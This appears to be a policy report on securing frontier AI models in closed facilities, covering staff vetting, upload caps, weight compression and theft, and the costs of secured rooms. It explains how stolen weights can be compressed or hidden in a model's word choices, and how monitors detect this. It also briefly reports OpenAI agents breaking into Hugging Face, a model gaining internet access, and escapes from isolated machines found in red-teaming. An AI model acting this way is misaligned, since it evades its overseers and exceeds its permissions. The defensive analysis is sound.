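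A US clearance normally requires citizenship, but a private employer generally may not reject someone because of the country they come from, and may not prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents unless a law or government contract requires it. Employers also may not ask about an applicant's psychiatric history before offering a job, and afterwards they may ask only if the question is relevant to the work. The government can ask clearance applicants some of these questions and speak to their doctors, although in Ivins's case it failed to use what his records contained.

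Companies have more freedom to monitor the computers they own, at least in the United States, if they tell their staff. They have less control over people who leave. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A former employee must still keep trade secrets, but the company can't stop them from taking a similar job at a competitor, where keeping those secrets may be difficult.

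### Objections to stricter vetting

Stricter vetting could drive away many of the people who build frontier models. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 researchers with a first degree from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions, slightly more than those with a first degree from the United States. A citizenship rule would exclude many of the Chinese-educated researchers, as the June 2026 directive shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of the company's newest models.

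Such a rule would also miss many thieves, since Manning, Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Rahman were all American citizens. The best argument for considering foreign ties is that a foreign government can coerce an employee by threatening parents who live within its reach. That is a reason to ask about an individual's circumstances and to offer help if someone makes a threat, but a poor reason to exclude everyone from a country.

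Investigations can also do lasting harm to innocent people. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, was accused of stealing nuclear weapon designs for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before the case largely collapsed. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him. Bunn and Sagan note that no court ever found that he had spied. In a facility that flags 200 honest people, a few may go through something similar but less severe, and their colleagues will notice if most of them were born in the same country.

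Privacy is a weaker objection to monitoring inside the facility than outside it. People who agree to work in a secured room can reasonably expect their employer to record what they do on its computers. Continuous checks on their bank accounts, travel and friends are much more intrusive, and a bored or vindictive manager could misuse the results. A developer could reduce that danger by letting only a small, separate team see the records and deleting them after a fixed period.

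Intensive monitoring might also silence people who want to report wrongdoing. An engineer who believes a company is hiding a dangerous test result may not complain if security staff read every message. US law offers some protection. Since 2016, people have been able to disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and a California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. But employees will find it hard to use these protections if they can't take evidence out of the building.

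Giving staff better ways to complain would also improve security. In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to visible action, which they consider neither difficult nor expensive. An outside inspector with the right clearance could handle complaints about the company itself by examining the evidence inside the facility.

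## What could still leave the room: weights, outputs and know-how

Vetting and monitoring make theft from a secured facility less likely. What a thief could still take depends largely on its size. A frontier model's weights fill an enormous file, so a facility can keep them from leaving by restricting how much data goes out. That restriction is less effective for outputs and know-how, because a working attack on a program may run to only a few pages, and a researcher can explain a better training method in conversation.

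### Size and time

An outbound limit is a physical cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. The shortest time in which anyone could send a file through it is:

time = size of the file ÷ outbound limit

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 terabyte of weights. Copying them out at 1 megabyte a second would take about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes a second it would take just over three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. A 10-kilobyte exploit would take one second to send over the slower connection.

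A cap on outbound data limits how much an attacker can steal, even if nobody detects the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outbound data, and the SL5 Standard calls for a cap built into the hardware.

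However, a thief can shrink the file first. Unlike developers, who need compressed models to run quickly, a thief can accept a damaged copy and use computing time to repair it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) made a model of 1.5 billion parameters 16 times smaller. After some retraining, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test had fallen by only 1.6 per cent. They think thieves could reach 100 times, partly because larger models seem to compress better. The evidence for this is less direct, since they did not recover a working frontier-sized model from such a small file.

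The compression figures are relative to weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so the file in the example, which uses one byte per parameter, would shrink by a factor of 8 to 50.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 12 days | 3 years |
| The same weights at an eighth of the size | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 5 months |
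| The same weights at a fiftieth of the size | 20 gigabytes | 6 hours | 23 days |
| A million 750-word answers, for training an imitation | 4 gigabytes | about an hour | 5 days |
| An exploit or a laboratory protocol | 10 kilobytes | a hundredth of a second | 1 second |

A slow theft gives defenders more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 per cent, a thief who needs three years will escape notice about once in 100,000 attempts, one who needs five months will escape 23 per cent of the time, and one who needs 23 days will escape 79 per cent of the time. Anyone setting a cap should therefore base it on the smallest useful copy of the model rather than on the file stored on the server.

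The cap also limits only data sent over cables. A terabyte fits on a fingernail-sized memory card, and Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed case for such caps, accepts that someone could still walk out with the weights on a drive. It suggests a building with a single entrance, thorough searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance crews of five who watch one another. These precautions are manageable if only a few technicians ever go in. But facility-only use brings in customers every day, so the operator would need to keep the machines in a separate part of the building from the customers' desks, with its own door and searches.

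### Why a public service needs a wider opening

A token is about four bytes of plain text, so a connection of 10 kilobytes a second can carry 2,500 tokens a second. That is enough for 50 answers at once if each appears at 50 tokens a second.

Public services carry far more data. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many developers' models, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). That total includes requests as well as answers, but even if only one token in 100 belonged to an answer, the answers would have averaged about 17 megabytes a second, more than 1,600 times what the slow connection could carry. At that rate, a terabyte would get out in 17 hours. OpenRouter's traffic is spread over many models, but customers also reach those models in other ways.

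Developers can reduce the data leaving the data centre by compressing the model's answers. In Redwood Research's scheme, copies of a weaker model run both inside and outside the protected data centre. The inside copy predicts what the strong model will write, and the data centre sends only enough information to correct the wrong predictions. The outside copy then reconstructs the full text. The post's optimistic guess is a tenth of a bit per token, which would let the 10-kilobyte connection carry 16,000 answers at once instead of 50. Its author gave the approach a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter scheme for the most capable models, in which a weaker model writes the reply and may ask the stronger one only questions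 with very short answers.

A thief who has taken over the server can also hide the weights inside ordinary answers. At many points the model has two almost equally good next words, and the thief's software can pick between them in a pattern that encodes part of the weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a way to catch this. A trusted second server reruns each request with the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, and checks whether it gets the same words. Rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even when no one is stealing weights, so the method gathers evidence over many answers before it raises an alarm.

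In simulations with four open-weight models, the detection method caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Some thieves who knew the seed could leak a few hundredths of a bit per token undetected for all 250 answers in the test. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. Leaking a 10-kilobyte secret would take fewer than three million, which one heavy user of AI agents might generate in a few hours.

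Facility-only use limits how quickly weights could leak through the model's answers, because users receive those answers only at desks inside the building. Suppose 50 people each take out one 10-kilobyte report a day. Even if every byte secretly carried part of the weights, removing the smallest compressed copy in the table would take about 110 years. A remote service with thousands of customers can't restrict its output nearly that much. But the reports still leave the building, and any one of them might contain an exploit.

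### Letting useful results out

The central difficulty with a closed facility is that people use it to produce results for the outside world, so its operator has to decide which results may leave. A software patch has to reach the computers that need it, and a drug design has to reach a laboratory that can make the drug.

Human review is the traditional way to stop dangerous outputs from leaving. Suppose the 50 users each submit one document every working day, or about 12,500 a year in total. If one document in 500 contains something dangerous and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, two or three dangerous documents will get out every year. If they catch 99 in 100, one will get out about every four years. These rates are invented, but whatever the real ones are, an exploit can get out through a single reviewer's mistake, while a thief sending out the weights has to go unnoticed for days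 or months.

Some dangerous results are easy to recognise. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing if it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results, such as a method that only speeds up an attack on a cipher, are much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert may still have to judge whether the theorem it proves is the right one.

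Green is writing about whether a result is correct, but a reviewer at the exit also has to judge what someone could do with it, which can be harder. A page of algebra might be a harmless curiosity or the missing step in breaking a widely used cipher. A chemist may have to test new molecules to find out which are poisonous. If the model's work is beyond the reviewers' expertise, they often won't be able to tell whether a result is dangerous. They could hold back everything they don't understand, but that would include much of the original work that justified the facility. If they let it all through, they would release the most dangerous results along with the most valuable ones.

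The facility could instead release only finished patches and keep the flaws and exploits inside. This is a sensible rule for software, since most users just need the patch, but it doesn't keep the flaw secret for long. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and often work out the flaw from what changed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then exposed, as WannaCry's victims were two months after Microsoft released its fix. The people who maintain the program will also want to know what a patch repairs before they accept it, especially if an AI model wrote it. The rule also doesn't help users in fields such as chemistry, or anyone else whose problem can't be solved with a patch.

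A third possibility is to classify the results. Apart from information about nuclear weapons, the US government can generally classify only what it owns, produces or controls, so it might first have to bring a company's discovery under a contract. Classification suits results that only a few cleared people need, but it works badly for a flaw in common software, because most of the people who could fix it have no clearance. Secrecy also wouldn't stop someone else from finding the same flaw. The stored results would become a target too, as the CIA's Vault 7 archive did.

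### The cryptography findings of December 2026

All of these difficulties arose together at the end of 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet.

Anthropic had published an earlier set of such findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so other researchers could build on the published results with little benefit to criminals.

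The later findings did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries about some current systems. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though a weakness could be serious without being easy to exploit soon.

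The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to stay within a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) account of the Times report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. In this account, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause.

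The companies, for their part, said in a joint statement on Anthropic's website on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause in research.

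It also did not name the affected algorithms. Instead, the companies urged everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

This approach gives defenders an instruction without the reason for it, which is probably the best option for a flaw that has no quick patch. But without the reason, system owners can't tell which of their systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check the findings. Rivals can also infer from the warning that there is something to find, and roughly which areas they can rule out.

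A secured facility would have made the notes and drafts harder to steal, and it would have suited the small team the NSA reportedly wanted. But the findings may be short enough for the researchers to remember, so the size of that team matters more than the facility's security. Someone would still have had to decide how much to tell the banks and software companies that rely on the old mathematics.

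Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, including time to assess a discovery and prepare a defence before it becomes public. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it in the open and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies, so a pause would not prevent an adversary from making them. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

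The joint statement gives her second point some support, since two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, although it does not say whether they found the same ones. Her argument is weaker against a short delay. Keeping a discovery secret is worthwhile if defenders can replace the old systems before someone else finds the same thing, and even a six-month delay would cover much of the companies' own move to the new standards. A pause in research is harder to justify than secrecy about results, because it also leaves defenders ignorant of what else is broken. The intelligence officials reportedly gave the best reason for a pause, which is that unfinished work is worth stealing, but better security would address that risk more directly.

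### Know-how in people and code

The techniques developers use to build models are as hard to contain as these findings, and many more people need to know them. These techniques, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, include designs for a model's internal structure, methods of preparing its training data, and ways of improving a finished model or running it more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, advances in them halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

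*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of an insight with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight has no immediate use and helps only someone with enough chips, data and skilled staff, though they can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the idea for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

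The study lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain insights, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones include questioning staff who don't realise what they are giving away, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These methods work well for stealing an idea, though they are poor ways to steal a terabyte of data. Twenty experts judged that even the weakest attacker in RAND's scheme, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could use several of the 44 routes, including former employees and exposed passwords. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of actual thefts, but they fit the public cases at AI companies, which mostly involve people taking documents or listening in.

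Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, matched to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
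| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Disconnected networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, staff reports on personal relationships |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Cleared staff, no remote work on protected insights, living quarters on site |

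The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The top two would change how a company works, and some of their measures may need government help. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would limit what a spy could learn, but it would also stop researchers from seeing connections between ideas in different compartments. That is especially awkward in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas about data, model design and training.

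A facility for customers would do little to protect this know-how, because customers don't need to see how the developer trained the model. The developer's own researchers hold that knowledge, and they would keep working in their usual offices unless the developer moved the research inside as well. Guarding the weights helps somewhat, since they can reveal part of how a model was built. Internal AI tools are another risk, because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may show an employee a technique from a compartment they have no permission to enter.

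The workshop participants agreed about the basic measures and about dividing up knowledge, but they disagreed about physical security. Several experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against hostile states. The dispute was generally about whether a company's ideas are valuable enough to justify the disruption, rather than about the facts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each developer.

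## What closed facilities cost in money, time and lost work

A secured room costs about twice as much to build as an ordinary office of the same size, and a Top Secret background investigation costs less than two weeks of a specialist's pay. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter could easily afford both. It would probably lose more from the work that people don't get done because they have to work inside the facility, but the evidence on lost work is much weaker than the evidence on construction costs.

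### Building the room

The most detailed official prices come from the US Army Corps of Engineers. Its *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gave military planners a worksheet for estimating what a SCIF adds to the price of an ordinary administrative building. The planner multiplies the ordinary price per square foot by factors for the SCIF's size, the threat from spies at the site, the need for shielding and the location.

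The worked example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters in the United States. The starting price is $252 a square foot. Stronger and more soundproof construction adds $202, and "security administration", which includes having a security team watch the builders, adds $227. These two extras come to $3.2 million. If the room also needed shielding against stray radio signals, the extras would rise from $429 to $631 a square foot.

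That guidance expired in 2014, and construction has become much more expensive since. The recent figures come from consultants and the trade press, who don't explain how they arrived at them. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large SCIFs at around $500 a square foot and small or complicated ones at more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000.

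SCIF space costs roughly double what standard office space does, according to *The Future of the IC Workplace* (Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE. The Corps's example gives a similar ratio for construction alone, at $454 for the SCIF against $252 for the office. With security administration included, the SCIF costs 2.7 times as much as the office, so it matters whether a builder's quote covers that administration.

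Standard government prices can also understate the cost. The current DoD (2026) pricing guide for military buildings excludes cybersecurity, some design costs and the installation of intrusion detection. Multiplying floor area by the standard price would therefore give too low an estimate, even before adding the secure walls.

The best available estimate of how long a secured facility takes comes from Adamo Security, a contractor that builds SCIFs. It says that even the smallest project rarely takes less than six months from bidding to accreditation and move-in. A building for 1,000 people would take much longer. Construction won't always be the slowest step, because software needs approval too. ChatGPT took almost seven months from announcement to launch on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where no new building was needed.

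### Clearing the users

The US government charges its agencies for background investigations, so the prices are public. The investigation for a Top Secret clearance, known as Tier 5, costs a little over $5,800, according to Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, a post on a job board for people with clearances. The price rose by 10 per cent for the 2026 financial year. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that carries out most investigations, is keeping its rates for initial vetting unchanged in 2027. The automated checks that follow cost $91.80 per person per year, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*.

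Jones cites an official progress report showing that the average Top Secret investigation fell from 163 days in the spring of 2025 to 57 days by early 2026. If a new user whose work is worth $300,000 a year could do nothing useful during that time, the longer wait would cost about $134,000 and the shorter one about $47,000. Both are many times the price of the investigation. Most people can do other work while they wait, so the real loss is smaller. But even 57 days would be a serious delay for an AI company that needed outside experts quickly, say to repair a newly discovered flaw.

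The last published national total is from 2017, when the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, put the annual cost of protecting classified information at about $18 billion. Roughly four million people held clearances at the time, so the average was about $4,500 each. The total is rough because agencies supplied their own estimates. The average is a poor guide to the cost of a full-time seat in a SCIF because many people with clearances rarely or never enter one. Both figures cover only agency spending and leave out the extra work staff would have finished in an ordinary office.

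### What people say about working inside

That missing figure is hard to estimate. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association whose members include many intelligence contractors, noted in 2023 that none of the many studies of remote work had focused on cleared intelligence staff. The available evidence is mostly the opinion of people who know the work well, some of whom would benefit from a change.

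The sources agree most about recruitment. INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023) quotes a SCIF manager who found it very hard to attract people who could earn more working from home. The paper suggests a bonus of about 25 per cent for anyone who spends at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. For someone on $200,000, that would be $50,000 a year, far more than the cost of building their desk. INSA doesn't explain how it chose 25 per cent, and its members employ the people who would receive the money, so the figure is better read as a negotiating position than as an estimate.

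Defense Department officials told Congress's auditors much the same in interviews for GAO's *Civilian Telework and Remote Work* (January 2026). In more than half of the 19 parts of the department covered, officials said they had lost staff to organisations that offered more remote work. Some also reported lower morale and retention among staff who couldn't work remotely, including those on classified projects. One hard-to-fill job attracted 30 local applicants, none of them qualified, and then 1,000 after managers advertised it as remote. These are officials' impressions, and GAO's main criticism was that the department had never formally evaluated any of this.

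A controlled experiment at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, supports the claims about retention. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 employees. Half came to the office five days a week, and the other half could work from home on two of those days. Resignations were a third lower in the second group, and performance reviews and promotions did not differ. The employees did ordinary office work with the same tools in either place, so the study doesn't show how a closed facility affects output. It does suggest that employers who require daily attendance will lose more staff.

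The opinions on output itself are less useful. INSA says productivity rose when intelligence staff worked more flexibly during the pandemic, but offers no data. Officials in all 19 organisations GAO studied said remote work had maintained or improved productivity, though many of those officials were running the programmes. Some also said that people shared less information informally when they worked apart. A closed facility would restore some of that sharing, because its users would sit in the same room.

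INSA reports that constantly having to move data from unclassified to secure networks burdens research staff, and that the obstacles differ between companies and agencies. Staff at a facility for AI use would have the same problem moving data both in and out.

In May 2020 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, told supervisors to find each employee enough unclassified projects to fill 20 per cent of their schedule. Linnebur and colleagues offer this as a model for other agencies. The order shows that managers thought a fifth of the work could be done outside a SCIF in an emergency, but it doesn't prove that these projects were the most useful work employees could have been doing.

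Moving work out of closed facilities also costs money. In *Moving to the Unclassified*, Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues (2018) reviewed earlier studies of telework, examined seven federal agencies and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They concluded that agencies might save on clearances, staff turnover and utilities but would have to pay for new technology, and might not save money overall. They advised agencies to base the decision on the mission rather than the savings. The study is the most systematic of this group, but it didn't measure what the same person produces inside and outside a SCIF.

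A middle course is for people to work in a secured room near their home. In *The Solitary Intelligence Officer*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mohr (2025) describes three years of working securely from Colorado as part of a team in Washington. As Mohr argues, this shows that the arrangement can work, but the evidence comes from one senior analyst who chose it. For an AI facility, it would mean several smaller sites on a closed network instead of one building, which would reduce travel costs but leave the network more exposed.

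### Researchers who had to travel to the data

The effects are better measured for academic economists, who work under rules that closely resemble facility-only use. The US Census Bureau holds confidential records on people and businesses. For years, outside researchers had to go to the bureau's headquarters near Washington to study them. In 1994 the bureau opened a secure room in Boston, and there are now more than 30 such rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks. Researchers need an approved project, a background check and a lifelong oath of secrecy. They can take results out only after an official has checked that the results don't identify anyone.

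The data rooms opened in different cities in different years, so *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) compared economists who had gained a room nearby with those who hadn't yet. After a room opened, local economists who worked with data published more in the leading journals, and policy documents cited them more often. Part of the gain went to economists who never used the confidential data, presumably because they learned from colleagues who did.

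The researchers could have used the data before the local room opened if they had been willing to travel. Evidently many weren't, or did less with the data when they went. A facility can therefore lose work that its own records wouldn't show, because people who might have had a good idea don't think the trip is worthwhile. Universities that were already improving may have been more likely to get a room, which would exaggerate the effect of opening one, although the staggered openings help separate that effect from the existing improvement.

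The study compares a nearby secure room with a distant one, so it doesn't measure the further gain from working at one's own desk. The bureau has since let some approved projects connect remotely, which may eventually make that gain measurable. The result is also a reason for optimism about closed facilities, because researchers who put up with the oath, the approvals and the checks on their results still did better work than they would have done without the data.

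### Secrecy and later invention

Keeping results inside a facility also has drawbacks, which can last a long time. During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The inventors could not tell anyone about their inventions or apply for patents abroad. Nearly all the orders ended soon after the war.

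*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) found that companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields. The shift lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after most of the secrets had become public. The orders also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced follow-on invention by others. But they do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of sight, as the government intended.

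A patent count misses inventions that companies kept as trade secrets, and the end of the war changed which technologies were worth developing. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a survey of managers. It is more relevant to how a facility handles its results than to the use of a secured room. If an operator held back every new method that its reviewers didn't understand, people who would have built on those methods might move permanently to other work.

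The Manhattan Project is the usual example of secrecy inside an organisation. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that this kept scientists from ideas they needed and slowed the work. Edward Condon, the deputy director at Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, largely over the security rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on weekly meetings where its scientists could discuss one another's problems.

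Richard Feynman recalled decades later that he took over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them that they were working on a bomb, and in the next three months they completed nine, about nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credited the soldiers' new enthusiasm. But they had also devised better ways of organising the machines, and Feynman had taken charge of the group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from ending the secrecy.

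Los Alamos also had at least three Soviet spies, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, attended many of the discussions that made the laboratory productive. Both supporters and opponents of limiting what each worker knows can therefore cite the Manhattan Project as evidence. It built a bomb in about three years under strict rules, and under looser rules it might have finished sooner and leaked more.

### OpenAI's bill for isolation and monitoring

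The closest evidence from an AI company comes from OpenAI, which tightened security on its research systems in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by having its attempts at tasks scored, for the latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many training and testing jobs involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more isolated systems. OpenAI says the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

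It gave no figure, but a very rough estimate is possible. The Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed investors' figures showing that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. That implies spending of about $19 billion, or $1.5 billion a week. If the pause idled a tenth of the company for two weeks, it wasted about $290 million, enough to build 290,000 square feet of SCIF at $1,000 a square foot. The tenth is a guess, and OpenAI could have used some of the idle chips for its product work and remaining research, which continued.

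Customers may not have noticed the pause, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Yicai reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the pause to affect releases further in the future. Yicai also mentioned people online who suspected that the announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. The account of the pause comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't easily rule out either explanation.

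Only some of these expenses would apply to a closed facility. OpenAI stopped runs that could execute code or reach the internet, built stronger barriers around them, removed shared services that an intruder might exploit, and moved the jobs over one at a time. Those steps were for isolation, and a sealed facility would require similar ones. The largest run was on hold because the company wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, and an air gap would not have supplied that evidence.

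Monitoring is a third expense. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing power being monitored, though the share varies widely between jobs.

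The 20 per cent applies to only part of what OpenAI runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure reflects internal research, that customers won't pay for it, and that the company hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing at that rate, the overhead would be 5 per cent of the total.

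In the earlier example of a closed facility, 1,000 heavy users needed about 580 chips, and monitoring all of their work would take about 116 more. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 and lasted four years, the monitoring would cost around $1,200 per user each year. A developer should want the same monitoring for a model it serves remotely, so most of this isn't a cost of closing the facility. Closing the facility wouldn't save the money either, because a disconnected network still needs monitoring. The CIA left its developers' disconnected network largely unmonitored and lost an archive of hacking tools.

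Isolation also needs repeated repair. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. The company then had its strongest models attack its own barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A building with no outside cable would rule out many of the paths to the internet, but it would also stop more of the work that needs internet access.

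Leaving models less isolated was expensive too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts who estimated that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The investigation probably cost much less than the delay, if the delay cost anything near $290 million.

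### What one seat costs in a year

These pieces can be put together in a simple model of a secured seat that someone uses full time:

annual cost = construction ÷ years of use + vetting + guarding + (share of output lost × value of output)

The table applies it to one facility with 1,000 seats and to 100 such facilities. Every input is an assumption except the prices for construction and vetting.

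| Item | Assumption | Per seat | 1,000 seats | 100,000 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 150 square feet at $1,000 each, used for 20 years | $7,500 | $7.5 million | $750 million |
| Vetting | A new user every five years, plus continuous checks | $1,300 | $1.3 million | $130 million |
| Guarding | 100 staff for every 1,000 seats, at $150,000 each | $15,000 | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
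| Lost work | 20 per cent of output worth $300,000 | $60,000 | $60 million | $6 billion |
| Total | | about $84,000 | $84 million | $8.4 billion |

The 100 staff are 40 guards, 10 security officers and 50 reviewers. The guards can keep eight posts occupied around the clock. Each reviewer checks 20 outgoing files a day, which allows every user to send out one file a day. The construction price is at the high end of the published range, so the estimated cost of the building should look high.

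Even so, if users lose 20 per cent of their output, the lost work costs eight times as much as the building. It would still cost more than the building at any loss above 2.5 per cent, or 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. At 38 minutes a day, it would cost as much as construction, vetting and guarding combined. Locking away a phone, going through the entrance twice and waiting for one file to be approved could easily take that long.

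The answer is more sensitive to who the users are, as these annual losses per seat show.

| Share of output lost | Output worth $150,000 | Output worth $300,000 | Output worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $3,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 per cent | $15,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 per cent | $30,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 per cent | $75,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |

The cost of lost work is less than the $7,500 construction cost only in the first two cells of the top row. An AI company's best researchers belong in the right-hand column or beyond it, which is one reason companies resist rules that an intelligence agency would consider normal.

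Nobody knows which row is right. *Take SCIFs* raises two possibilities, a 20 per cent loss and a tenfold drop (90 per cent), which would cost $60,000 and $270,000 a year in this model. The Pentagon official who compared government systems with a home subscription described a loss of more than 90 per cent, but only on one task. A developer could cheaply get a much better estimate by giving similar tasks to two groups of its engineers and having one group work in a sealed room for a month.

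The loss here is measured against using the same model over a network. Working in the facility may still be better than having no access to the model. If the model doubles someone's output and the facility then reduces it by 20 per cent, they still produce 60 per cent more than they would without the model. The census researchers were in roughly this position, since for most of that period the alternative was to go without the data.

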